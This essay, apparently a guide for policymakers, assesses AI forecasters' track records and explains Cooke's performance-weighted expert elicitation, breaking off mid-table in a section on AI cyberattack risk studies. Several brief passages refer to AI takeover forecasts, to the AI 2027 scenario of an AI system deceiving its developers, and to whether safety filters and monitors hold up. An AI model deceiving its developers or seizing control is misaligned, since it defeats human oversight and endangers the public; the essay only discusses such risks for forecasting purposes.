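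Todd sits on the panel and scored himself along with everyone else. He had been more optimistic than most and still underestimated progress in mathematics and programming, though he did well on the length of task that AI can complete. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster rate would last, so he often made the mistake of forecasting something halfway between the old rate and the new one. The tournament's advice to extend the trend would not have settled which rate to use, since a forecaster first has to choose how far back the trend begins.

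Todd reckons that superforecasters underestimated AI progress the most and experts somewhat less, while the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. When company heads said something would take six months, it tended to take between six and 18. This record is hard to reconcile with Goldman's advice to trust whoever has less at stake, because company heads gain from high expectations and still predicted the pace of AI better than most people with less to gain. Their access to unreleased models probably explains much of their success, but knowing what the next model can do does not make someone a good judge of whether it is safe.

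A good forecaster also revises their forecasts after a mistake. In the spring of 2026, LEAP repeated a question about how much AI will have affected society by 2040, on a scale where 8 stands for a technology of the century, such as electricity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters, who had been more sceptical, raised their average about twice as much. Three-quarters of all participants stayed within a point of their first answer.

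### The Millennium problems

In August and September 2025, LEAP's members forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of these seven mathematics problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one. The median expert gave a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). The superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. A quarter of the experts put the chance by 2030 at 50% or more, and another quarter put it at 10% or less.

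On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents, working for 88 hours, had settled the Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that a computer checked the proof. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous of the Millennium Prize problems. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of code and that independent mathematicians confirmed its steps with several checking programs.

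Yet the panel's question for 2027 will almost certainly resolve as "no". It can resolve as "yes" only if the Clay Institute reports that someone has found a solution, and the institute waits at least two years after publication. A proof published in the autumn of 2026 therefore can't qualify before the autumn of 2028. The gap between publication and the institute's report was seven years for the only problem solved earlier, so the question for 2030 could also resolve as "no".

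Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel, had read those rules. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he explains that they let him put 2027 at 2%, almost zero, while giving 40% for 2030, twice the panel's median. Todd gave 7% for 2027 and now calls that "woefully off". Both will get excellent scores:

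| Forecast for 2027 | Brier score if "no" (the rules) | Brier score if "yes" (what AI did) |
|---|---|---|
| Mayland, 2% | 0.0004 | 0.96 |
| Todd, 7% | 0.005 | 0.86 |
| Median expert, 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

The order reverses depending on which column the minister reads, and neither column fairly measures Mayland's 2% forecast, which was a judgment about the Clay Institute's procedures. Others gave low forecasts for different reasons. One wrote that current AI did not seem able to do this sort of creative mathematics. A minister who saw only the numbers would credit that person with the same success as Mayland. The panel also collects written reasons, which are more useful than the scores here because they distinguish forecasters who expected the mathematics to be too hard from those who expected the paperwork to be slow.

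Hardly anyone outside the panel did better. In a survey from December 2024 cited by Todd, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem of this kind. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was among the few who predicted it, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". This is a reason to trust Schmidt somewhat more and Marcus somewhat less on the future of AI mathematics.

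### Yudkowsky, Christiano and the Olympiad

The individuals a minister is likely to meet are harder to score than groups, because they seldom answer the same questions. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano were an exception in 2021. Christiano expected AI to improve fairly smoothly, with somewhat weaker systems transforming the economy before very powerful ones arrived. Yudkowsky thought progress could be abrupt, with little warning from trend lines. They spent a long time looking for a near-term event to which their theories gave different odds, and settled on AI's performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

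*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records two forecasts of whether AI would be able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the 2025 contest. Christiano gave it less than an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. AI succeeded, which favours Yudkowsky by a likelihood ratio of at least 0.16/0.08, or 2 to 1. At that ratio, a minister who had trusted them equally should now give Yudkowsky's view of AI progress a probability of about 67%. If AI had failed, the ratio would have been 0.92/0.84, only about 1.1 to 1 in Christiano's favour, because both had expected it to fail.

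Christiano said beforehand that if an AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Yudkowsky would earn one bit of credit (a factor of two), and his own probability of an abrupt takeoff would rise from about 30% to about 50%. Because he had published these numbers, he could hardly explain the result away later. He also wanted more bets. It would take seven independent results of this size, all going the same way, to favour one man by more than 100 to 1.

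The tournament's participants faced a similar question the following year. The experts gave 8.6%, close to Christiano's 8%, while the superforecasters gave 2.3%, less than a third of his figure. On this evidence, the two rivals were closer to each other than either was to the best generalist forecasters.

An AI winning Olympiad gold is some evidence about how fast AI gains abilities and weak evidence about whether it gains them in jumps. Neither man's probability of that result depended on whether anyone can make a powerful system safe. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Christiano was predicting very rapid progress and a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and was calling for a pause until alignment and security had greatly improved. A minister who had used the Olympiad result to choose between two policies would now find both men asking for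 a halt.

### Garfinkel's case against deferring to Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky has been writing about AI since the 1990s, so his record is unusually long. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, argued that this record gives people no reason to adopt Yudkowsky's very high estimates of the chance of doom. Garfinkel was addressing readers who could not assess Yudkowsky's arguments and had moved their own estimates towards Yudkowsky's out of respect. He did not try to rebut the arguments themselves.

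Garfinkel's two clearest examples are old. In 1999, Yudkowsky expected advanced nanotechnology by about 2010 and thought it would more likely than not destroy humanity. A couple of years later, he thought his own small group had a good chance of building a superhuman AI by around the same date. Garfinkel's other examples are more debatable. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky argued that one project might leap far ahead of the rest of the world without enormous amounts of computing power. Since then, several companies have advanced more or less together by using more and more computing power. Garfinkel also thought Yudkowsky had treated early arguments for AI risk as nearly conclusive when they had serious gaps.

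Yudkowsky objected to the use of statements he had written at around age twenty and had long since publicly disowned. Other readers said Garfinkel had listed Yudkowsky's failures and left out his successes, most importantly that he had taken advanced AI seriously decades before most researchers did. Some thought it was misguided to judge his track record at all, because anyone who cares about the question should examine the arguments.

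That last reply doesn't help the minister, who is consulting track records because they can't evaluate the arguments. The complaint about selection is stronger, since a track record has to include both successes and failures. The objection about age is also reasonable, as long as the same cut-off applies to successful predictions. Starting the count in 2003 excludes the nanotechnology forecast and leaves only a few checkable predictions. The debate with Hanson counts somewhat against Yudkowsky, and the Olympiad counts somewhat in his favor.

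The early failures and the later success may also have a common cause. Yudkowsky has usually expected technology to move faster than other people do. That habit tends to produce accurate forecasts only when progress is fast, so a forecaster who has it will look better or worse depending on when the record begins. Garfinkel was right that this record does not justify special deference to Yudkowsky, but it doesn't justify ignoring him either. Apart from the dispute over early arguments, everything on the list is about what technology would do and when. Whether alignment is as hard as Yudkowsky believes is still unresolved.

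### Kokotajlo and AI 2027

In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, published *What 2026 looks like*, a year-by-year story of the near future. Nardo (2026) checks it claim by claim in *Forecasting alpha is running out*. Kokotajlo foresaw that programs for predicting text would become chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves while working on a problem, and then agents. He was right that AI companies would earn enough by 2023 to pay for training runs costing over $100 million, and about right on how much computing the largest run of 2024 would use. He was mostly wrong about politics and culture, where he expected a flood of AI propaganda, an internet split into separate ideological zones, and AI persuasion that shifted people's political views.

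These claims were precise and made early, and together they are much harder to get right by luck than a single yes-or-no question. Selection still has to be allowed for, because many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021 and readers went back to the scenario that had turned out to be accurate. But Kokotajlo's next scenario can't have been picked in hindsight, because it had a large audience from the day it appeared.

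*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes AI automating its own research and becoming superintelligent during 2027. It has two endings, one in which developers slow down and one in which they race. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year for these events, but thought it more likely than not that they would come later. Critics who judge the paper as a firm prediction of 2027 therefore misstate its forecast.

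The authors graded the first part themselves. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July 2026 they revised this to about 75%. Some individual results:

| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 85% on a standard software-engineering test by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue reaches $18 billion | About $20 billion |
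| An AI company is worth $500 billion by June 2025 | October 2025 |
| The leading company's yearly revenue reaches $38 billion by September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| China centralises its AI laboratories by mid-2026 | Did not happen |

Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated the 65% by averaging over categories of prediction. If they had counted each prediction separately, the mean would have been 75% and the median 84%. They explain their choice and publish the full list, so sceptics can check the calculation. They also chose the less flattering method, which counts in their favour. Even so, people who grade their own forecasts have many such choices, and a minister would do better to ask someone else to grade them.

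Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues have changed their dates several times. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for when AI could replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By 10 November the whole team thought that AI better than any human AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed progress. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) based this on an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. If that is right, the speed-up from AI is about 1.7-fold, which is five months ahead of the scenario. But METR said it would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and at the bottom of that range the speed-up from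 AI would be only about 1.2-fold.

A good forecaster should revise a forecast as evidence arrives, but revisions make the record harder to score, because a forecaster who has published four dates can later point to the most accurate one. A policymaker's staff should score each version for the period when it was current.

Kokotajlo's record is a good reason to read *AI 2027* and to plan for the possibility that very capable systems arrive within a year or two. It supports the technical half of the scenario much better than the rest. As Nardo observes, the course of AI increasingly depends on how governments and the public respond, and these forecasters have predicted those responses less well. Nardo also credits them with predicting misalignment through abstract reasoning, but lists no prediction of that kind among their successes. Lifland and Kokotajlo's 65% comes from measures such as benchmark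 scores, revenue and computing power, so it does not show whether *AI 2027* is right about how an AI system comes to deceive its developers, or what would stop it.

### Why safety methods leave so few records

A record of forecasting capabilities helps the minister judge how much time there is. If the forecasters with the best records expect superhuman AI soon, waiting five years for better evidence is riskier. But A, B and C could agree on when it will arrive and still disagree about the method.

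Forecasts about methods are scarce partly because they are conditional. C predicts that B's method, stepwise deployment, will end in disaster if the country relies on it, and A predicts that a system without goals will be safe if someone builds it. If the minister chooses A's method, nobody will find out what B's would have done, so C's prediction can never be scored. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 follow-up study tried to get round this problem by having worried and sceptical forecasters look for events before 2030 that would change their minds.

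AI may eventually help policymakers judge forecasts about AI. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. That gives policymakers an inexpensive baseline for any adviser who claims to foresee the next few years of AI. Researchers don't yet know how well the skill carries over to conditional questions, and this is hard to test because only one branch of each condition ever happens.

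In the meantime, the staff can search each adviser's past writing for narrower predictions that have since been tested. If A wrote in 2023 that a certain kind of filter would fail against determined users, and companies then deployed it, the staff can check whether it failed. They can also check B's forecast that a monitoring method would still work on the next generation of models. Each adviser may have made too few of these predictions to show who has better judgment. But an adviser who confidently predicted that a method would fail should have to explain the error if the method then worked for three years, and an adviser who has never made such a prediction has no track record on the minister's question.

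## Weighting experts by measured performance

If an adviser has no track record on a minister's question, the minister's staff can build a small one in an afternoon. They ask the adviser a dozen or so questions whose answers they know and the adviser does not, then count how often the adviser is right. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, turned this idea into a formal method in the late 1980s. He called it the classical model because of its links to classical statistics, and analysts have since used it with more than a hundred panels of experts.

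The last step of the method is performance weighting, which combines the experts' estimates and weights each one by the expert's test score. The usual alternative, equal weighting, gives every expert the same weight and needs no test.

### Seed questions and target questions

Each expert answers two sets of questions. The target questions are the ones the policymaker needs answered, and nobody knows the answers yet. The seed questions come from the same field, and the analyst knows the answers or soon will. For one seed question, a panel at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated how many of 11,277 raw ground beef samples tested positive for Salmonella in 2016 (the answer was 200).

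General-knowledge questions do not work as a test. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, warn against questions such as the population of Venice, because experts answer them no better than other people and the results don't predict performance in the experts' own field. According to Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, the best seed questions concern facts in the experts' own subject that will be published soon after the session. If a panel meets in November to forecast childhood vaccination in Europe in 2030, the analyst can ask about recent figures that the World Health Organization will publish in December. When no suitable facts are due for publication, analysts use unpublished data or a related subject. For example, a panel on a parasite in one species of oyster answered seed questions about the same parasite in a different species.

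Experts answer each question with three numbers, their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. They think the true value has a 5% chance of being below the first number, a 50% chance of being below the second (the median) and a 95% chance of being below the third. An expert might answer the beef question with 80, 250 and 600, which means their best guess is 250 and they think there is a 90% chance that the true value is between 80 and 600.

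### The calibration score

The three percentiles divide the possible answers into four intervals. If an expert is well calibrated, the truth should fall below the 5th percentile 5% of the time, between the 5th and the median 45% of the time, between the median and the 95th another 45%, and above the 95th the remaining 5%. The calibration score, which Cooke also calls statistical accuracy, measures how well the expert's results fit this pattern:

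calibration score = P(χ² > 2N × Σ s ln(s/p))

N is the number of seed questions, s is the share of true answers that fell in each interval, and p is the share that should have fallen there, (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). The sum runs over the four intervals, and an empty interval adds nothing. χ² is a chi-squared variable with 3 degrees of freedom, which statisticians use to judge whether expected and observed counts differ by more than chance would produce. A perfect fit makes the sum zero and the score 1. The score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would fit at least this badly by chance.

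Suppose an expert, Adams, answers ten seed questions by giving a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each. One true answer falls below the 5th percentile, four fall between the 5th and 50th, four between the 50th and 95th, and one above the 95th. Comparing these observed shares with the expected ones gives 2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45), or 0.044. Multiplying by 2N, which is 20, gives 0.89. A chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 0.89 with probability 0.83, which is Adams's score and the highest possible with ten questions.

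Of the ten true values, three fell below Baker's 90% ranges, two between the bottom of the range and Baker's median, two between the median and the top, and three above the range. The ranges missed the truth six times in ten, so Baker is badly overconfident. The sum that measures how far these counts differ from those expected of a well-calibrated expert is 0.751. Multiplying it by 20 gives 15.0, which corresponds to a calibration score of about 0.002.

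| True answers in the four intervals | What the pattern suggests | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | Good calibration | 0.83 |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | Ranges perhaps a little too wide | 0.55 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | Some overconfidence | 0.10 |
| 1, 9, 0, 0 | Best guesses always too high | 0.003 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | Severe overconfidence | 0.002 |

The score does not reward a best guess for being close to the truth. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who gave identical answers to ten questions, except that four of one expert's medians were exactly right. That expert scored 0.39 and the other 0.83, because the formula counts an exact hit as falling in the lower middle interval, which upset the balance between intervals. Hanea and Nane advise analysts to treat all scores above about 0.05 as equally good. But the weights depend on the exact scores, so the expert with four perfect guesses could get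 about half as much weight as the other.

### The information score

An expert could do well on calibration by giving ranges so wide that they say very little. A second score rewards experts for concentrating their probability on fewer values. For each question, the analyst finds the smallest interval that contains every expert's percentiles and the true answer, if it is known, and extends it by 10% at each end. The expert's score on that question is

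information score = Σ p ln(p/r)

where r is the share of this whole interval that each of the expert's four intervals covers. An expert who spreads probability evenly over everything scores zero. On a scale from 0 to 100, percentiles of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, and percentiles of 40, 50 and 60 score about twice as much. The analyst averages the scores over all the seed questions. Because the whole interval depends on everybody's answers, an expert's information score can change when a colleague joins the panel.

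### From scores to a combined forecast

The analyst multiplies each expert's calibration score by their information score. Within a panel, calibration scores often differ by a factor of thousands and information scores usually by a factor of about three, so calibration affects the result far more. Suppose Baker's ranges are twice as informative as Adams's, with information scores of 2 and 1. The products are then 0.0036 for Baker and 0.83 for Adams, so Baker gets 0.0036/(0.83 + 0.0036), or about 0.4% of the weight.

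Experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff get no weight. To choose the cutoff, the analyst tries each expert's calibration score in turn, combines the experts who remain, and scores the combination on the seed questions as if it were another expert. The analyst keeps the cutoff that gives the combination the highest product of calibration and information scores. The cutoff also makes the scoring rule proper over a large number of questions.

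To combine the forecasts, the analyst first turns each expert's percentiles into a full distribution by spreading the 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% probabilities evenly within their intervals. The combined probability of any outcome is the weighted average of the experts' probabilities. If an expert with 70% of the weight gives a 20% chance that losses will exceed a billion dollars, and one with 30% of the weight gives a 60% chance, the combined forecast is 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 60%, or 32%. In a common variant, the weights change with each question, so an expert who gives an unusually wide range on one question gets less weight on that question.

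Averaging the experts' percentiles is simpler than averaging their probabilities, but it can produce a forecast that none of them believes. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives the example of one expert whose range is 0 to 1 and another whose range is 10 to 11. Averaging the ends of the ranges gives 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging the probabilities leaves most of the probability near the two original ranges, so a policymaker can still see that the experts disagree. On the beef question, the average of 48 experts' medians was 533, while the medians of the combined distributions were close to the true value of 200.

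### The Great Lakes, ice sheets and a volcano

A study of Great Lakes shipping, published by Rothlisberger and colleagues in 2012, illustrates the whole procedure. The St Lawrence Seaway lets ocean ships into the lakes, and the ships bring invasive species. The Seaway's benefit to shippers is easy to calculate, but nobody can observe what the lakes would be like if it had never opened. The study therefore used estimates from nine experts, who answered 13 seed questions and 41 target questions. The seed questions covered quantities that government reports later revealed, such as the weight of fish landed in 2006.

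All nine experts were established in the field, yet their calibration scores ran from 0.45 to less than two billionths. The method gave about 65% of the weight to one expert, 35% to another and none to the other seven. The performance-weighted combination scored 0.93 for calibration, better than either expert alone, while the equally weighted combination scored 0.04. The two combinations had similar medians, but the equally weighted ranges were about a third wider. From the performance-weighted forecast, Rothlisberger and colleagues put the damage at about $138 million a year. They calculated that closing the seaway to ocean ships would take 49 years to produce a net benefit.

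Scientists have also used the classical model to estimate how much melting ice sheets will add to sea levels. Officials on the Caribbean island of Montserrat relied on it for more than two decades to deal with a volcanic eruption that began in 1995. Volcanoes suit the method well because the same experts can make repeated forecasts and soon see what happened.

### Tests against equal weighting

In early comparisons, performance weighting beat equal weighting in 44 of 45 studies. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that the comparison used the same product of scores, on the same seed questions, both to set the weights and to judge the resulting combinations.

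The ideal test would use the target questions, but analysts later learned the answers in only two of those 45 studies. Researchers therefore use cross-validation, setting the weights on some of the seed questions and testing them on the rest. Cooke and colleagues did this for 49 studies from after 2006, with 530 experts and 580 seed questions. They set the weights on about 80% of each study's seed questions and repeated the test for every possible way of choosing that 80%, which means 45 tests for a study with ten seed questions.

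Performance weighting had the higher average score in 42 of the 49 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this one-sided would occur about twice in ten million tries.

Performance weighting's advantage came from narrower ranges. On the questions held back for testing, the average calibration score was 0.43 for performance weighting and 0.54 for equal weighting. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average about 0.5, so both did reasonably well, although a test on two or three questions can't detect much. A minister deciding how high to build a sea wall may gain a great deal from a narrower range, but one who mainly fears a rare disaster has more need of a range wide enough to include it, and on that point the results slightly favour equal weighting.

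### Whether experts really differ

Weights are useless if experts' scores differ only by luck. An expert may have been tired or happened to know the topics that came up. Cooke and colleagues tested this by scrambling the panel in each study 1,000 times. They dealt out the answers to each question at random to imaginary experts, so that one might get Adams's answer to the first question and Baker's to the second. If only luck separates the real experts, their scores should look much like those of a scrambled panel.

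A panel with some consistently good experts tends to have a higher average calibration score than its scrambled versions. For example, Adams and Baker's actual scores, 0.83 and 0.002, average 0.42. If scrambling divided their good and bad answers evenly, each would have counts of 2, 3, 3 and 2, and the average would fall to 0.10.

In 42 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average was higher than those of most scrambled panels. In 20 studies, it was higher than those of 95% of the scrambled panels, a result luck alone would produce in only two or three studies. Cooke and colleagues estimate that luck could account for the differences in about a fifth of the studies. In the rest, some experts were consistently better than others across the questions in their study.

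Cooke and colleagues go too far in concluding that this also refutes the idea that equal weighting is at least as good. Even if experts really differ, ten questions may measure the difference too poorly for performance weights to help. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) found something similar in forecasting. Weights estimated from past performance beat equal weights in simulations, even with few observations, but gave no clear or consistent benefit on the real data, which included inflation and exchange rates.

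### What the 65% figure means

Cooke and colleagues report that performance weighting gave a "65% improvement" in predicting the true values. The figure does not mean that weighting experts by their scores removes 65% of their error, though a policymaker could easily read it that way.

The simple average of the experts' medians, which is roughly what people get when they ask a panel for best guesses, had a typical error 1.65 times as large as that of the performance-weighted forecast. If the simple average is off by 100, the performance-weighted forecast is off by about 61. Most of that reduction came from combining the experts' full distributions instead of their medians. Doing this with equal weights reduced the error by a factor of 1.46, from 100 to about 68. Weighting by performance reduced it by a further factor of about 1.13, to 61.

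Even the 1.13 may be too high for new questions, because Cooke and colleagues calculated it on the seed questions that had set the weights. They also had to leave out ten predictions in which the performance-weighted median was exactly right, which lowered the figure. Eggstaff and colleagues had earlier tested the weights on questions held back from setting them, and they also found a benefit. The performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equally weighted one in 74% of their 75 million test predictions. The 75 million is less impressive than it sounds, because the predictions came from repeatedly dividing up the questions in a few dozen studies.

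Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, explains why averages of best guesses do so badly. Some experts' errors are so large that the average may never settle on a value, however many people join the panel. Adding experts makes such an average worse, but it improves the panel's calibration when the experts state probabilities. A policymaker without time to prepare seed questions can still ask every expert for a range and weight the resulting distributions equally, which captured most of the improvement in these studies.

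### Unstable weights

A few answers can change the weights greatly. If Baker's ranges had contained two more of the ten true answers, giving counts of 2, 3, 3 and 2, Baker's calibration score would have been 0.10. With the same information score, Baker's weight would have been 20% instead of 0.4%.

In real studies, too, an expert's weight can depend heavily on which seed questions are used. A 2018 study of ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 seed questions. Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights 560 times, leaving out a different set of three questions each time. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to 100% depending on which questions were left out. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that cross-validation supports the method and not any particular set of weights, so it offers little assurance to a minister, who will have only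 one panel and one set of weights.

More seed questions help. Cooke originally recommended eight to ten, and Hanea and Nane now recommend at least 15. Critics think far more are needed. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) cites Bolger and Rowe's calculation that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments. Requiring that many is reasonable for ranking two good experts, but far fewer are needed to identify someone like Baker, whose 90% ranges miss the true value more than half the time.

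Related questions are a problem here too. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, points out that seed questions often ask for the same quantity in several regions or years. If an unexpected recession lowers ten such figures, an expert who was wrong only about the recession seems to have made ten separate mistakes. In Calleo's simulations, a test that should reject 5% of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68% of them. In three social science studies, 18 to 21 seed questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, even an unlimited number of questions carries no more information than about 15 independent ones.

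The simplest correction replaces N in the calibration formula with the number of independent questions to which the set is equivalent. If the ten questions Adams and Baker answered were equivalent to only six independent ones, Baker's calibration score would rise from 0.002 to 0.03 and Baker's weight from 0.4% to 6%. When Calleo applied corrections of plausible sizes to 45 published studies, more than 5% of the weight moved between experts in 29% to 44% of the studies. Shared causes may also explain part of the scrambling result, because an expert who happened to guess the recession correctly would look better than colleagues on every question it affected.

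### The dispute over cross-validation

Researchers have disagreed since 2008 about how to test performance weighting fairly. Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the others and checked how well they forecast the missing question. Performance weighting did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng used the same approach on 28 studies and found a significant advantage for performance weighting, but it disappeared when they extended the work to 40.

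Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, reply that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weighting. They imagine two experts predicting coin tosses, one who gives heads an 80% chance and one who gives it 20%. After five heads and five tails, both have done equally well, so they get equal weight and the combined forecast is 50%. If one of the tails is removed, the first expert has done better on the remaining nine tosses and gets four times the weight. The combined forecast for tails drops to 32%, and it is then scored against the removed tail. Removing a head lowers the forecast for heads in the same way. Over ten tosses, the test makes the weighted forecast look about a hundred times worse than the original 50% forecast.

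The bias is real in this example, but an even split of tosses is an extreme case. With seven heads and three tails, the weighted forecast would beat an equal one by about 1.6 to 1 on the same test. Removing one question at a time also shows how much the forecast depends on a single answer, which policymakers should want to know.

Eggstaff and colleagues tried every possible division of the questions in 62 studies, and performance weighting won in 45. Colson and Cooke used the same program on 33 newer studies. Performance weighting won in 23 when they averaged over divisions of every size, and in 26 when they used 80% of the questions to set the weights. They chose 80% because smaller sets of questions give very unstable weights, but it is also one of the proportions at which performance weighting does best.

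The evidence suggests that performance weighting usually beats equal weighting by Cooke's own measure. Cooke and his collaborators produced much of this evidence, though they have published the data for others to check. They also found that different research teams' programs gave inconsistent results for the same studies, and they corrected some errors in Eggstaff's program.

A policymaker cannot assume that a particular panel will follow the general pattern. In a study labelled San Diego, performance weighting did better than equal weighting on the questions used to set the weights, but worse on the questions held back, however many were held back. Colson and Cooke suggest testing performance weighting on held-back questions for every new panel, and considering equal weights if it does worse. The test takes little extra work because it uses answers the analyst already has.

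### Discussion instead of weights

Discussion among experts may improve their forecasts more than performance weighting does. In *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, Hanea, McBride and colleagues studied 150 people who forecast political and economic events, such as whether Turkey would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Ocalan by a certain date. In groups of about ten, participants made a private estimate, saw everyone else's, discussed the question online and then made a second private estimate. Most participants were more accurate the second time. Performance weights improved one group's forecasts only slightly, and the difference could have been due to chance.

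This comparison was a difficult test of the weights, because Hanea and colleagues applied them only to people already selected for accuracy in earlier years, who probably differed less from one another than members of an ordinary panel would. The evidence that discussion helps is also incomplete. No group made a second estimate without discussing the question first, so people may have improved simply by thinking again. Participants who posted more comments were more accurate, but they may also have been the ones who knew or cared most about the subject.

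Williams and colleagues compared the methods directly in 2019, when they needed estimates for a trial of a diagnostic test for motor neurone disease. In the Sheffield method, experts first give their own estimates, then discuss them and agree on what an impartial observer who had heard the whole discussion would believe. The Sheffield method did better than performance weighting and equal weighting, although the comparison used only one panel. However, a confident or senior person can dominate the discussion, and experts who make exclusive claims may never agree on what an impartial observer would believe.

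A policymaker can combine group discussion with performance weighting. The experts can discuss the questions to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, then give their final estimates privately. The analyst can then weight those estimates by each expert's measured performance.

### When one expert gets all the weight

The method gave all the weight to a single expert in 13 or 15 of the 33 newer studies that Colson and Cooke examined, depending on the type of weights. The other experts had prepared for the panel and answered every question, and some may have been leaders of their field. A minister would have to explain why their forecasts received no weight.

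Part of the explanation is that most experts fail the test. About three-quarters of the 530 experts had calibration scores below 0.05, and many scored far lower. Combining their forecasts with a good expert's often makes the result less precise without making it more reliable. In the cross-validation of the 49 studies, performance weighting's average score was about twice that of equal weighting where all the weight went to the best expert, and 1.4 times elsewhere.

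Experts with no weight can still affect the result, because their answers help set the range of possible values for each question. Hanea and Nane give the example of an earlier ice-sheet study, in which removing one such expert reduced the calibration score of the combined forecast from 0.7 to 0.3. Even so, these experts may reasonably feel that affecting the calculation is not the same as having their opinion heard.

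Performance weighting is hardest to defend when even the best expert is poorly calibrated. In a study labelled Nebraska, one of four experts received all the weight despite a calibration score of only 0.03, while the equally weighted combination scored 0.37. Overconfident experts can be well calibrated as a group if they are wrong in different directions, because combining their narrow ranges produces a wide one. The standard software scores both combinations, so the analyst can see which is better calibrated before the policymaker does. In a case like Nebraska, the policymaker should use equal weights.

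### From the seed questions to the target

All these tests compare experts' performance on some seed questions with their performance on others. None shows directly that someone who estimates last year's fish catch well can also estimate what it would have been without the seaway. The analyst has to argue that the two tasks require the same knowledge, and experts whose judgments are given less weight have good reason to challenge that argument. A policymaker can ask all the experts to approve the seed questions before anyone answers them. In the 2018 ice-sheet study, agreeing on the best questions took longer than thinking them up.

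Some subjects have no suitable seed questions. Colson and Cooke say that expert judgment works best for quantities that somebody could measure in principle but not in practice, such as how poisonous a new substance is to people. Toxicologists have measured many other substances and tested the new one on animals, which gives them relevant experience and gives an analyst material for seed questions. The method works poorly when a field has no related measurements or when outcomes depend heavily on how people choose to behave, and questions about AI catastrophe have both problems.

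## Applying performance weights to AI risk

Cyberattacks are among the easier AI risks to estimate, because specialists have already seen many attacks. SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, ran two studies of AI-enabled attacks in 2025. It turned to experts because there is little data on harm that can be linked directly to AI (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*).

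Both studies followed the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), in which experts make private estimates before and after a group discussion. Neither study used seed questions, and both weighted all experts equally.

### Two studies of AI-enabled cyberattacks

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity specialists how much AI would raise a criminal group's chance of creating working malware for an attack on a large American company. Professional forecasters had put the chance at 25% without AI. For each of five puzzles from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the specialists estimated the chance if the group had an AI model that could solve that puzzle but none harder. They met online for two hours in two groups and spent 15 minutes on each puzzle. The table shows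 each group's average final estimate.

| Fastest human team's time on the hardest puzzle the AI can solve | More worried group | Less worried group |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% |
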